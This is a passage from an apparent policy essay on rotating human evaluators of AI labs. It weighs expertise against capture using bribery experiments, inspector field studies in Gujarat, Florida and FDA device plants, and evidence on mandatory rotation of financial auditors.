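The signaling argument fits red teaming quite well, because someone who breaks through a model's safeguards displays the skill that labs hire for, and the hope of a job may make them try harder. It fits the review of a company's risk report less well. The most useful criticism there may be that the company should not release its model yet, and a lab may respect the person who writes that without wanting to hire them. Che also models a single encounter, as De Chiara and Schwarz point out, so his argument does not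 cover a regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years.

Repeated dealings can also support good behavior. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) models public utilities, whose regulators often later work for them. When managers and regulators serve limited terms that end at the same time, firms have very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve on this outcome if each side bases its actions on what happened before.

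AI evaluation has a similar legitimate exchange. If an evaluator handles a lab's sensitive information responsibly, the lab shows the evaluator more next time. METR's unexpectedly deep access at Anthropic may be an example. Frequent rotation could hinder this kind of trust as well as the corrupt kind. If the law required labs to open their systems to evaluators, evaluators would depend less on trust and rotation would do less harm.

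### How long should an overseer stay?

A simple formula can make the trade-off between skill and attachment concrete. It is only an illustration, with assumed numbers.

Let t be the number of years an overseer has spent with one lab. Suppose the overseer has gained a share 1 − exp(−t/a) of the skill the job requires, and keeps a share exp(−t/b) of the independence he or she arrived with. After a years the overseer has about 63% of full skill, and after b years about 37% of the original independence. The quality of the oversight is the product of the two:

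quality = (1 − exp(−t/a)) × exp(−t/b)

Because expertise and independence are multiplied, quality is zero if either is zero. Quality starts at zero, rises as the overseer learns, and later falls as growing attachment outweighs further learning. Setting its slope to zero gives a peak at t = a ln(1 + b/a), which is 1.1 years when a = 0.5 and b = 4.

The best fixed term is longer than that, because each new overseer starts as a beginner. It ends when the current overseer's quality has fallen from its peak to its average over the term so far. For a = 0.5 and b = 4, this happens at about 2.2 years. If learning is slower, with a = 2, the best term is about 4 years.

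| Assumed a (learning), years | Assumed b (attachment), years | Peak quality at | Best fixed term | Average quality, best term | Average quality, one-year term | Average quality, four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 years | 4.0 years | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With slow attachment (b = 4), a term that is somewhat too long lowers quality only slightly. For fast learners, a term of four years instead of the best length of 2.2 reduces average quality from 0.57 to 0.52. A term that is too short can do more damage. For slow learners, a one-year limit reduces quality by more than 40% compared with the best length. In the last row, where people become attached faster than they learn, no term length gives good results.

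The formula also assumes that a newcomer knows nothing, which is too pessimistic for someone who has just evaluated another lab. If evaluators who learn slowly and form attachments slowly arrive with half the skill, the best term falls from 4 years to about 1.3, and average quality rises from 0.32 to 0.53. The case for moving evaluators between labs is therefore much stronger if most of what they know is useful at any lab. However, the formula also assumes that every move fully restores independence, which it won't if the evaluator already has friends at the next lab.

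### Abbink's bribery game

The first laboratory test of staff rotation as a measure against corruption began with a June 1998 directive in which the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. The economist Klaus Abbink doubted that this would work. People also bribe in one-off dealings, as the scandals over Olympic venues had shown, and earlier experiments comparing cooperation between fixed and changing partners had produced mixed results. One had found more cooperation when partners changed.

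Abbink reported his test in a 1999 working paper, *Staff Rotation*, and published it in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Most subjects were students at the University of Bonn, mainly of law and economics. Half played firms and half played public officials, though the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery.

In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer its official between 0 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers. If the official accepted, he or she received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest option that paid each of the two players 36 talers and a corrupt one that paid the firm 56 and the official 30. The corrupt option also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose all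 their earnings.

Abbink's corrupt option was bad for the group but potentially good for the firm and the official. If the firm offered 6 talers and the official accepted and chose the corrupt option in return, each ended the round with 48 talers instead of 36, while the other players lost 48 talers between them. But the official already had the money when choosing, and could save another 6 talers by choosing honestly. A purely selfish official would choose honestly, so a firm expecting to deal with one should never offer a bribe.

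For the rotation treatment, Abbink ran three sessions of 18 people and had the computer re-match firms and officials at random every round. He compared the results with two earlier sessions in which 18 pairs stayed together for the whole game.

| Measure | Fixed pairs | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official chose the corrupt option | 43.3% | 14.3% |
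| Average payoff per player per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Bribes fell by 43.7% and corrupt decisions by 67%, differences that are statistically significant on one-sided tests at the 5% and 1% levels respectively. Firms offered less, and officials who received an offer were less likely to make the corrupt decision in return. They were about as willing to accept the money as before, so some kept it and decided honestly.

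These effects are large, but the sample is small. Because players within a rotation group influenced each other, Abbink had only nine independent groups to compare with his 18 fixed pairs. The fixed pairs also came from an earlier experiment, so he did not randomly assign people to the two treatments. He used the same software and almost the same instructions, so the comparison is reasonable, but the two sets of students may have differed.

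In the 14.3% of cases that remained, officials did a favor for somebody they could not identify and who could not knowingly reward them later. Firms treated officials as a group. After a corrupt decision, they offered on average 1.20 talers more in the next round than after an honest one, although they were usually facing a different official. With fixed pairs, the difference was 3.43 talers. Some of the reward for leniency therefore went to the next official, as might also happen across a profession.

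Rotation in Abbink's experiment was more thorough than anything an AI oversight body could arrange, because firms and officials could not recognize each other. The computer drew each partner from a group of only three, so a firm often met the same official again without either knowing it. Evaluators and lab staff belong to a small community and often know each other, so the experiment probably overstates what rotation would achieve among them.

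### Later bribery experiments

Two more recent experiments support Abbink's main result but suggest a different mechanism. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favor if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but it reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted, and with it the number of harmful decisions. Abbink had found nearly the reverse, with fewer offers and no change in acceptance.

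In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, players in both countries acted as officials. Those who took a bribe more often kept the money without returning the favor when rotation paired them with strangers. German players acting as firms anticipated this, and under rotation they offered bribes less often and in smaller amounts.

In all three experiments, rotation made officials less likely to do what the firm wanted, but its effect on the firms' offers was less consistent. A lab might well keep offering favors to a changing set of evaluators, out of habit or in the hope that some will respond. The number of favors offered would then be a poor measure of whether rotation was working, and the evaluators' decisions would be a better one.

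### Auditors who rotate

A bribed official knows the decision is corrupt, but an auditor's leniency is usually more ambiguous, and the auditor often stands to gain only the chance to keep the client. Two accounting experiments are closer to the auditor's situation.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) compared regimes with a retention rule, a rotation rule, both or neither. A retention rule requires the company to keep its auditor for a set time, so it can't threaten to dismiss one who objects. Under a rotation rule, the auditor has to leave eventually, which limits the future fees that a friendly report can protect. Subjects playing auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in management's favor when rotation was mandatory.

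One would expect this result from the favor condition, with future fees in place of f. It is more relevant to Accenture, which Anthropic will pay, than to METR, although the prospect of keeping its access may influence METR much as a fee would.

Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015), in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, found that rotation can have opposite effects depending on the auditor's frame of mind. According to Posner (2015), they had college students compete for points by making decisions like those of auditors and company managers. Half assessed how dishonest the manager was, and the other half assessed how honest. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first directs attention to reasons for doubt. Bowlin and colleagues treated the dishonesty question as the counterpart of professional skepticism, the questioning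 attitude that auditing standards require.

Rotation improved audit quality when auditors were thinking about honesty but worsened it when they were thinking about dishonesty. Thomson Reuters reported the conclusion that rotation and a skeptical mindset "interact to the detriment of audit effort". The headline of the University of Illinois' *Study* (2015), that rotation "inhibits rather than encourages auditor skepticism", gives only half of the result. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2024) published a one-page correction to the paper.

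One possible explanation is that rotation and skepticism partly substitute for each other. A trusting auditor may grow complacent with a familiar client and benefit from a change, while a skeptical auditor is already alert and loses what they had learned about the manager. If so, rotation might help evaluators who check a lab's own account of its safety work more than it helps red teams, who are assigned to assume that something is wrong. But students playing for points differ greatly from a professional red team, so this idea would need its own test.

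### Student subjects and short games

Students are reasonable subjects for testing whether people trade favors more readily with a partner they will meet again, but they are less useful for estimating how often trained professionals would do it. Abbink's subjects had no professional code to break and very little to lose. At his exchange rate, the 6 talers an official gave up by choosing the corrupt option were worth 18 pfennigs, or about 9 euro cents. Average earnings were about 36 German marks for an hour and a half. The size of the effect could be quite different for people whose choice might damage a career or a friendship.

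Winn avoided the first of these problems by recruiting experienced professional auditors. In *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, Winn studied rotation of the partner who leads an audit, where the audit firm keeps the client. The auditors put in less effort in the year before a mandatory change of partner. A high risk of inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of auditors, reduced this drop.

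In the favor example, the last period is the safest, because an overseer about to leave has no future favors to protect. The example doesn't account for effort, though. Winn's auditors show that someone about to leave also has less reason to work hard on a file that a colleague will soon take over. An AI oversight body with fixed terms could expect some of its evaluators to work less hard near the end of their terms, unless somebody checks their final reports. Those checks would be sensible anyway if the evaluators are looking for jobs at the time.

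The short duration of the games is harder to fix. Abbink's subjects finished thirty rounds in just under an hour. That is enough time to learn whether a partner returns favors, but not to make a friend or adopt an industry's outlook, so these bribery experiments provide almost no evidence on cultural capture. The experiments also leave out expertise. An official who only chooses between two buttons is as competent in the first round as in the thirtieth, so changing partners destroys no knowledge. Abbink says explicitly that his data do not measure the drawbacks of rotation, including training, higher salaries and officials who are less familiar with their cases. Estimating those drawbacks requires records of real inspectors who have had years to learn their work.

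## Field studies of inspectors: random assignment and repeat visits

Field studies of inspectors in factories, restaurants and medical device plants mostly examine what happens when the same inspector returns repeatedly. The best evidence on random assignment comes from a pollution experiment in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and exhaust, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could disqualify an auditor for an inaccurate report, and no audit firm could serve the same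 plant for more than three years in a row.

The three-year limit, a form of rotation, did not keep auditors honest. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. A plant whose auditor had reached the limit could choose another lenient firm, and a reputation for leniency brought auditors new clients.

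Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this market for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
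- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

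Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. This let them compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

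The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollutants and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

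An honest report was most likely to bring severe penalties for the dirtiest plants. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the readings were less than 50% over the limit.

### Why random assignment can't take the credit

Plants under the new system received all of its parts at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor who is paid too little to take measurements will still make them up. Without back-checks, an auditor can keep the higher pay without doing the work, or share it with the plant. Back-checks do less good if plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency remains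 valuable.

The evidence on the individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check there. The experiment provides no comparable evidence on random assignment.

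The researchers could rule out that the new system had simply attracted better auditors. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The same firms in Gujarat became much more honest when their incentives changed, although some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. But these auditors spent about three days a year at a plant, which leaves little time for cultural capture, so the result is better evidence about bargains between auditors and plants than about friendship.

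### When the same inspector returns

Restaurant inspectors in Florida notice more on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) compares a new inspector's first visit to a restaurant with the previous inspector's second visit. The new inspector reported 13–18% more violations. Jin and Lee adjusted for how strict each inspector generally was, because otherwise replacing a lenient inspector with a strict one would look like a benefit of sending someone new.

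The effect was smaller in factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for child labor, unsafe buildings, unpaid wages and other violations of the standards that Western brands set for their suppliers. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations.

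The company chose auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, not at random. None of these criteria has an obvious connection with how many violations a factory had. Short and colleagues also compared each factory only with itself, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the result.

They estimated the effects of several other things in the same way:

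| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported (average 6.5) |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | +0.14 |
| The team is mixed instead of all male | nearly +0.5 |
| The factory is having its second audit instead of its first | −0.9 |

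Who paid for the audit therefore mattered about twice as much as whether an auditor had been there before. Some managers of auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same people back could make an audit faster and cheaper, so rotation could lose those savings even where it improves the results.

A count of violations shows only what the inspector wrote down. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) instead uses whether a medical device plant later had to recall a product, which does not depend on the inspector. It covers seven years of inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the same person's second visit and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results also became less reliable predictors of future recalls.

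*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes a study of 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants. The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for an extra $800,000 in travel. That would be inexpensive at $8,000 per recall prevented, but the estimate assumes that the repeat visits caused the extra recalls. The FDA did not assign its investigators at random, and it may have sent the same person back to plants that were riskier in ways the researchers couldn't see.

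According to the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, the result of a plant's previous inspection did not predict whether the investigator had been there before. Plants making the devices that need the strictest approval had more repeat visits, but the main analysis adjusts for this. The association also held among routine inspections alone.

The same appendix has a finding that matters more for the design of rotation. Of the 1,570 repeat visits, 1,147 were back to back, meaning the same investigator had done the plant's previous inspection. In the other 423, somebody else had inspected the plant in between. Back-to-back visits were associated with more recalls, but each return after a gap was associated with about 40% fewer. I would not rely on the exact figure, because 423 visits is a small sample.

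### New to the site or new to the job

The newcomers in these studies were new to a site, but many had years of experience elsewhere. Losing that experience can reduce reported violations more than familiarity with a site does. In the factory audits, teams reported more violations the longer their most senior member had worked for the auditing company, though each extra year added less than the one before. Short and colleagues estimate that a team whose senior member has five years at the company reports about 20% more violations than one whose senior member has one year. Replacing a returning veteran with a beginner would therefore raise reported violations by about 4% because the beginner is new to the site, and lower them by about 17% because the beginner has less experience.

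Job-specific training also helped, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors who had taken seven more of the company's courses, on subjects such as detecting false payroll records, reported about one more violation per audit.

In the device plants, by contrast, the number of inspections an investigator had done at other plants had almost no association with later recalls. The two studies measure different outcomes, and an experienced inspector may write up more violations without preventing more product failures. It would still be unwise to rotate staff so fast that nobody stays in the profession for five years. Unlike a short limit on the whole career, moving evaluators between sites keeps their general skills.

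### Leniency, blind spots or a better site

A returning inspector may report fewer violations for at least three reasons. Familiarity may have made the inspector lenient. The inspector may have stopped noticing some violations, or may keep looking in the same places. Or the site may have fixed the problems found last time, in which case the shorter report reflects a real improvement.

Factories improved over time. A factory's fourth audit found 2.8 fewer violations than its first, about nine times the difference that a returning auditor made. Anyone who simply compared first visits with later ones would mistake most of this improvement for leniency. Short and colleagues avoided this mistake by controlling for the number of previous audits. In Florida, improvement would have left fewer violations for the new inspector, who came after the old one but still found more. Improvement also can't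 explain why recalls became more common.

It is much harder to distinguish leniency from inattention. Jin and Lee think attention is the likely reason for the difference in Florida, and an earlier paper of theirs supports this. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) examines a handheld device that reminded Florida's restaurant inspectors of 1,000 possible violations. Inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state introduced it. A reminder helps an inspector who forgot to check the refrigerator, but it should do little to change the mind of one who is protecting a friend. The evidence is not conclusive, because a reminder might also make a deliberate omission feel more awkward.

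The device-plant data are also ambiguous. Investigators on repeat visits were about as likely as others to give a plant the most serious result. There is therefore no sign that they became more lenient, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Enno Siemsen, one of the researchers, suggested that plants may relax their standards once managers know the investigator. If so, the investigator either missed the decline or chose not to report it.

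The auditors' intentions were clearer in Gujarat. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, with some readings far from the limit. Instead, the readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that someone knew what reading the plant needed to pass.

The best design would randomly assign each site either its previous inspector or an equally experienced one who is new to the site, and then back-check the work of both. Random assignment would account for differences between sites, and the back-check would show the site's actual condition on the day. A missed violation could still be either an oversight or a favor, so researchers would also need a record of what the inspector had examined. None of these studies did all of this. The Gujarat study had random assignment and back-checks but did not compare returning auditors with new ones.

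### Few labs and little ground truth

An experiment of this kind would be very hard to run on AI evaluators because there are so few labs. Suppose familiarity reduced the number of findings per AI evaluation as much as it did in the factories, from 6.5 to 6.2. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,100 evaluations in each group, even if the counts varied only by chance. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated only about 30 models. AI oversight bodies will have to decide about rotation without good measurements of its effect on their own staff.

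Random assignment is more practical. A large institute could draw lots among its qualified staff for each evaluation, and a group of nonprofits could do the same among its members. At present, labs often choose their own evaluators. The Gujarat results, however, come from a package of reforms, and a lottery for evaluators whom the lab still pays would omit much of that package. A court had also made the Gujarat audits compulsory, and about 30% of the plants still failed to submit one in a given year, while most AI evaluation is voluntary. The plants that cut their pollution were the ones facing serious penalties, whereas in Britain nobody has to act on a disputed finding about a model.

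AI labs also take longer to learn than restaurants. METR's evaluators at Anthropic had to make sense of the company's internal data and research practices. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor has to put a lot into learning a client, as in financial auditing. The Florida figure of 13–18% probably overstates the benefit of rotating a lab's overseers often, since an inspector new to a kitchen already knows nearly everything the job requires.

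Alternation could preserve more of that knowledge. One team would evaluate a lab's model, a second team would evaluate the next, and then the first would return. At the device plants, this pattern was associated with fewer recalls. In the favor model, however, a ban on returning works better. For evaluators who take no fee from the lab, blind spots and a shared outlook seem a bigger danger than bribes, so alternation looks like the better choice. It requires at least two teams that can do the same job at each lab.

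Back-checks would be easy for some AI findings. If a red team reports that a certain prompt gets past a model's safeguards, another team can try the prompt on the same version of the model. A failure to find anything is harder to check, because the second team may miss the same flaw. Judgments that a risk report is unconvincing, or that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers, also can't be compared with a measurement. Incidents after release provide some evidence, as recalls did for medical devices, but for the worst risks that evidence would come too late.

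Overseers could create some ground truth by planting flaws themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI institute could train a hidden flaw into a model and give it to evaluators along with ordinary models. This would require a lab's cooperation or a model with public weights, and it would test only for flaws somebody thought to plant. But evaluators would not know which models had been altered, so they would have a reason to examine all of them carefully, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to be careful when any reading had a one in five chance of a back-check.

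## Accounting data on mandatory auditor rotation

Financial auditors have worked under rotation laws for decades. The law sets the date of each handover, whether or not anyone is unhappy with the audit, so researchers have thousands of forced changes to study. Financial auditors also resemble commercial AI overseers because the company under audit pays them, as Anthropic will pay Accenture.

### Changing the partner or changing the firm

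An audit firm such as Deloitte or KPMG puts one of its partners in charge of each client's audit. Under partner rotation, that partner must hand the client to a colleague after a set number of years, while the firm keeps the client and its fees. Under firm rotation, the client must hire a different firm. In AI oversight, if METR were evaluating Anthropic, partner rotation would mean that another METR employee took over leading the evaluation, and firm rotation would mean that another organization, such as Apollo, replaced METR.

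Partner rotation interrupts the friendship between an audit partner and the client, but the new partner still works for a firm that wants next year's fee. Firm rotation also ends the firm's fees from that client, but it loses much more knowledge of the client because the whole audit team leaves.

American accountants adopted partner rotation in the 1970s, after Congress had investigated their industry. The lead partner had to leave a client after seven years and stay away for two. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shortened the limit to five years for both the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit. Some people wanted Congress to require companies to rotate audit firms as well. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributes the milder outcome to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry.

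When the SEC, the US securities regulator, wrote the detailed rules, it had to decide how far down the audit team to require rotation. One commenter calculated that the draft would force one multinational's auditor to replace 181 partners in 88 countries. The final rule covers partners who make important accounting decisions or deal regularly with the client's management, but not technical specialists. Partners below the top two may stay for seven years, so that a partner can spend two years learning about a client and then lead its audit for five. Firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners are exempt if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviews all of those audits at least every three years. Many AI evaluators are small enough to need a similar exemption.

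The European Union requires both kinds of rotation. Its Regulation 537/2014 applies to "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

| Who must rotate | Longest stay | Shortest time away |
|---|---|---|
| US lead and review partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other US audit partners covered by the rule | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firms | 10 years, with extensions | 4 years |

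Member states may set shorter limits. They may also let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the client puts the audit out to public tender after the first ten, or up to 24 if the client hires a second firm to audit jointly. In exceptional cases, a national authority can add two more years. A company with joint auditors could therefore legally keep the same firm for 26 years, even though the rule is meant to prevent auditors from becoming too familiar with their clients.

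Italy has required firm rotation since 1975. South Korea introduced it in 2006 and abandoned it within about four years. In the United States, the PCAOB began reconsidering firm rotation in 2011. Its chairman, James Doty, said inspectors were still finding "examples of seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, replied that there was little to gain by moving from partner rotation to firm rotation.

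Opponents could also cite a 2003 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. According to vLex's *Audit rotation misinformation*, the office doubted that firm rotation was the most efficient way to improve audits, because the previous auditor's knowledge would be lost. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea the following year.

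### American partners under the five-year limit

Nobody can observe directly how good an audit was, since clean accounts may be the work of a careful auditor or simply of an honest company. Researchers therefore use substitutes. The commonest one starts with accruals, the part of a company's profit that has not yet come in or gone out as cash, such as unpaid customer bills. Managers estimate many of these amounts and can push them up or down. A statistical model predicts a normal level from the company's sales growth and its plant and equipment, and the rest counts as discretionary:

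discretionary accruals = actual accruals − predicted accruals

A large remainder, positive or negative, suggests that the auditor let managers distort the numbers. But an unusual year can also produce a large remainder even if the accounts are honest, so the measure is noisy.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) had unusually good data for *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* because the PCAOB gave them confidential records of who led each audit, for how long and with how many hours of work. The records covered 3,333 clients of six large US audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and, according to CPA Practice Advisor, included 2,385 mandatory changes of partner.

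Almost none of the measures of audit quality changed over a partner's five years with a client. The measures included accruals, two scores that estimate the likelihood of fraud, and the findings of PCAOB inspectors. The sample was large enough to detect a change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets per year, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets.

The one clear exception was that companies announced more restatements (corrections to published accounts) in the two years after a new partner arrived. Some new partners probably found mistakes their predecessors had missed. In the audit firms' internal inspections, the rate of major problems also rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure, compared with an average of 8.8%. This hint of decline falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.093), and with so many measures, one or two such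 results would be unsurprising.

Gipper and colleagues reached the same main conclusion in the version later published in *The Accounting Review*. Every partner in the data had to leave after five years, so the study cannot show what happens when someone stays for fifteen. Five years may be too short for attachment to do much damage. American auditors also face lawsuits, PCAOB inspections and investor scrutiny, any of which might keep partners honest even when they have become fond of a client.

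Evidence from China suggests that these other checks matter. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed companies under a five-year partner limit that took effect in 2004. Audit quality improved in the three years after a forced change of partner. The improvement was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing auditors, and absent where legal institutions were stronger. AI evaluation looks more like the provinces with weak institutions, because no regulator inspects evaluators' work as the PCAOB inspects audits. But AI evaluation has few competing evaluators, so the Chinese result only partly supports rotating them.

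### The partner who knows a successor is coming

A new partner can improve an audit by taking a fresh look. Rotation may also improve the departing partner's last audit, because that partner knows someone else will soon read the files. Accountants have trouble separating these effects because most data show only the finished accounts.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) avoided this problem by using Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Auditors made adjustments more often in the departing partner's final year before a mandatory change and in the new partner's first year. A fresh look could explain the second increase but not the first, when the old partner was still in charge. The most likely explanation for the first is that departing partners did not want their successors to find errors. Adjustments also reflect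 the auditor's own work more directly than accruals do, although a company that submits a sloppier draft will need more of them.

If both of those years are unusually good, a study that compares them will find no effect of rotation. A straight line fitted through all five years can also miss the pattern, because good years at either end largely cancel out. Gipper and colleagues fit such a line in their main quality tests, so their result is strong evidence against a steady decline but weaker evidence against a dip in the middle.

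An upcoming change could equally make a partner careless, as it did in Winn's experiment. Italian partners may have a similar problem, because a firm there can audit a client for nine years but a partner can do so for only seven. If the first partner stays all seven years, the next has only two before the firm must give up the client.

EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, from an EU-funded project in Ukraine, summarizes a 2026 study of these partners by Mazza and colleagues, which found that clients received lower-quality audits when their partner had only a short time left. A partner with two years left has less reason to study the client and less time to use what they learn. Term limits and rotation rules could combine to create the same problem for AI evaluators. If an institute appointed people for five years and moved them between labs every three, everyone would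 get only two years at the second lab.

The threat of a successor's review also depends on who the successor is. Under partner rotation, the successor is a colleague at the same firm, who may not want to expose an error that would embarrass them both. CUHK Business School raises this doubt about rotation in China, where incoming and outgoing auditors often have close connections. A successor from a competing firm, as under firm rotation, has more reason to expose errors.

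A new auditor needs its predecessor's files. EU law requires an outgoing audit firm to share with its successor the confidential reports it wrote for the client's audit committee. A similar rule for AI would have to cover evidence that the public cannot see. If another evaluator replaced METR at Anthropic, it could check METR's reasoning only with access to the material that Anthropic had redacted. Currently, Anthropic would decide whether to grant that access.

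### Italy's forced changes of firm

The evidence on changing whole firms is less favorable. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran et al., 2015) uses Italian data on fees, hours and earnings. In its first year with a client, a new audit firm worked 17% more hours than normal but charged 16% less, or about 28% less per hour. It later charged enough above the normal fee to more than recover the discount. The outgoing firm did not cut its effort in its final year but charged 7% extra.

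Clients' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. An earlier Italian study found much the same using a different measure. The stock market regulator cautioned audit firms more often in their first year with a company than in any other, according to Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*. Gipper and colleagues also found that PCAOB inspection findings rose in the first year after an American company changed audit firms. In these cases, losing knowledge of the client seems to have hurt audit quality more, at least at first, than the fresh look helped it.

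But all the Italian auditors knew they would have to leave. Comparing their early years with their later ones shows the drawbacks of inexperience, but not how they would have behaved without a limit. Without one, the hope of keeping a client for decades might have made them more lenient.

One group of researchers studied how the hope of reappointment affected auditors in Italy, where companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014) predicts lower quality in the first two terms, when the auditor still wanted to be reappointed. Bocconi University's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* reports that audit quality was highest in the last term.

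This fits the idea that auditors become stricter when they can no longer seek renewal. It also fits learning, because by the third term the auditor has had six years to understand the client. Whichever explanation is correct, an AI institute could replace three renewable appointments with a single longer one, which would remove the pressure at renewal without losing knowledge.

### Why the studies disagree

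Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the term of the auditor-client relationship and the quality of earnings*, found that American companies with longer-serving audit firms had better earnings quality, measured with accruals, after controlling for factors including company age, size and industry. Opponents of rotation can cite this as evidence that an auditor's experience with a client improves audits more than familiarity harms them. But these companies were free to keep or change their audit firms, and those that change may already be in trouble, so a short relationship can be a result of bad accounts.

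The same thing happens with partners. Gipper and colleagues separated early departures with an ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion, from those without one. Restatements and inspection findings were unusually common before the unexplained departures. Audit firms evidently remove some partners after poor work. Anyone who treated these departures as routine rotations might credit rotation with improvements that came from replacing weak partners.

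The results also depend on the statistical model. In the simplest analysis by Gipper and colleagues, discretionary accruals fell significantly as partners stayed longer, which would suggest that experience improves audits. The relationship was no longer significant when they controlled for the client's risk, its operations and the audit firm's tenure, and it shrank further when they compared each client only with itself. Some earlier studies could not make such adjustments, and one American study that found a benefit from longer partner tenure used only 90 observations.

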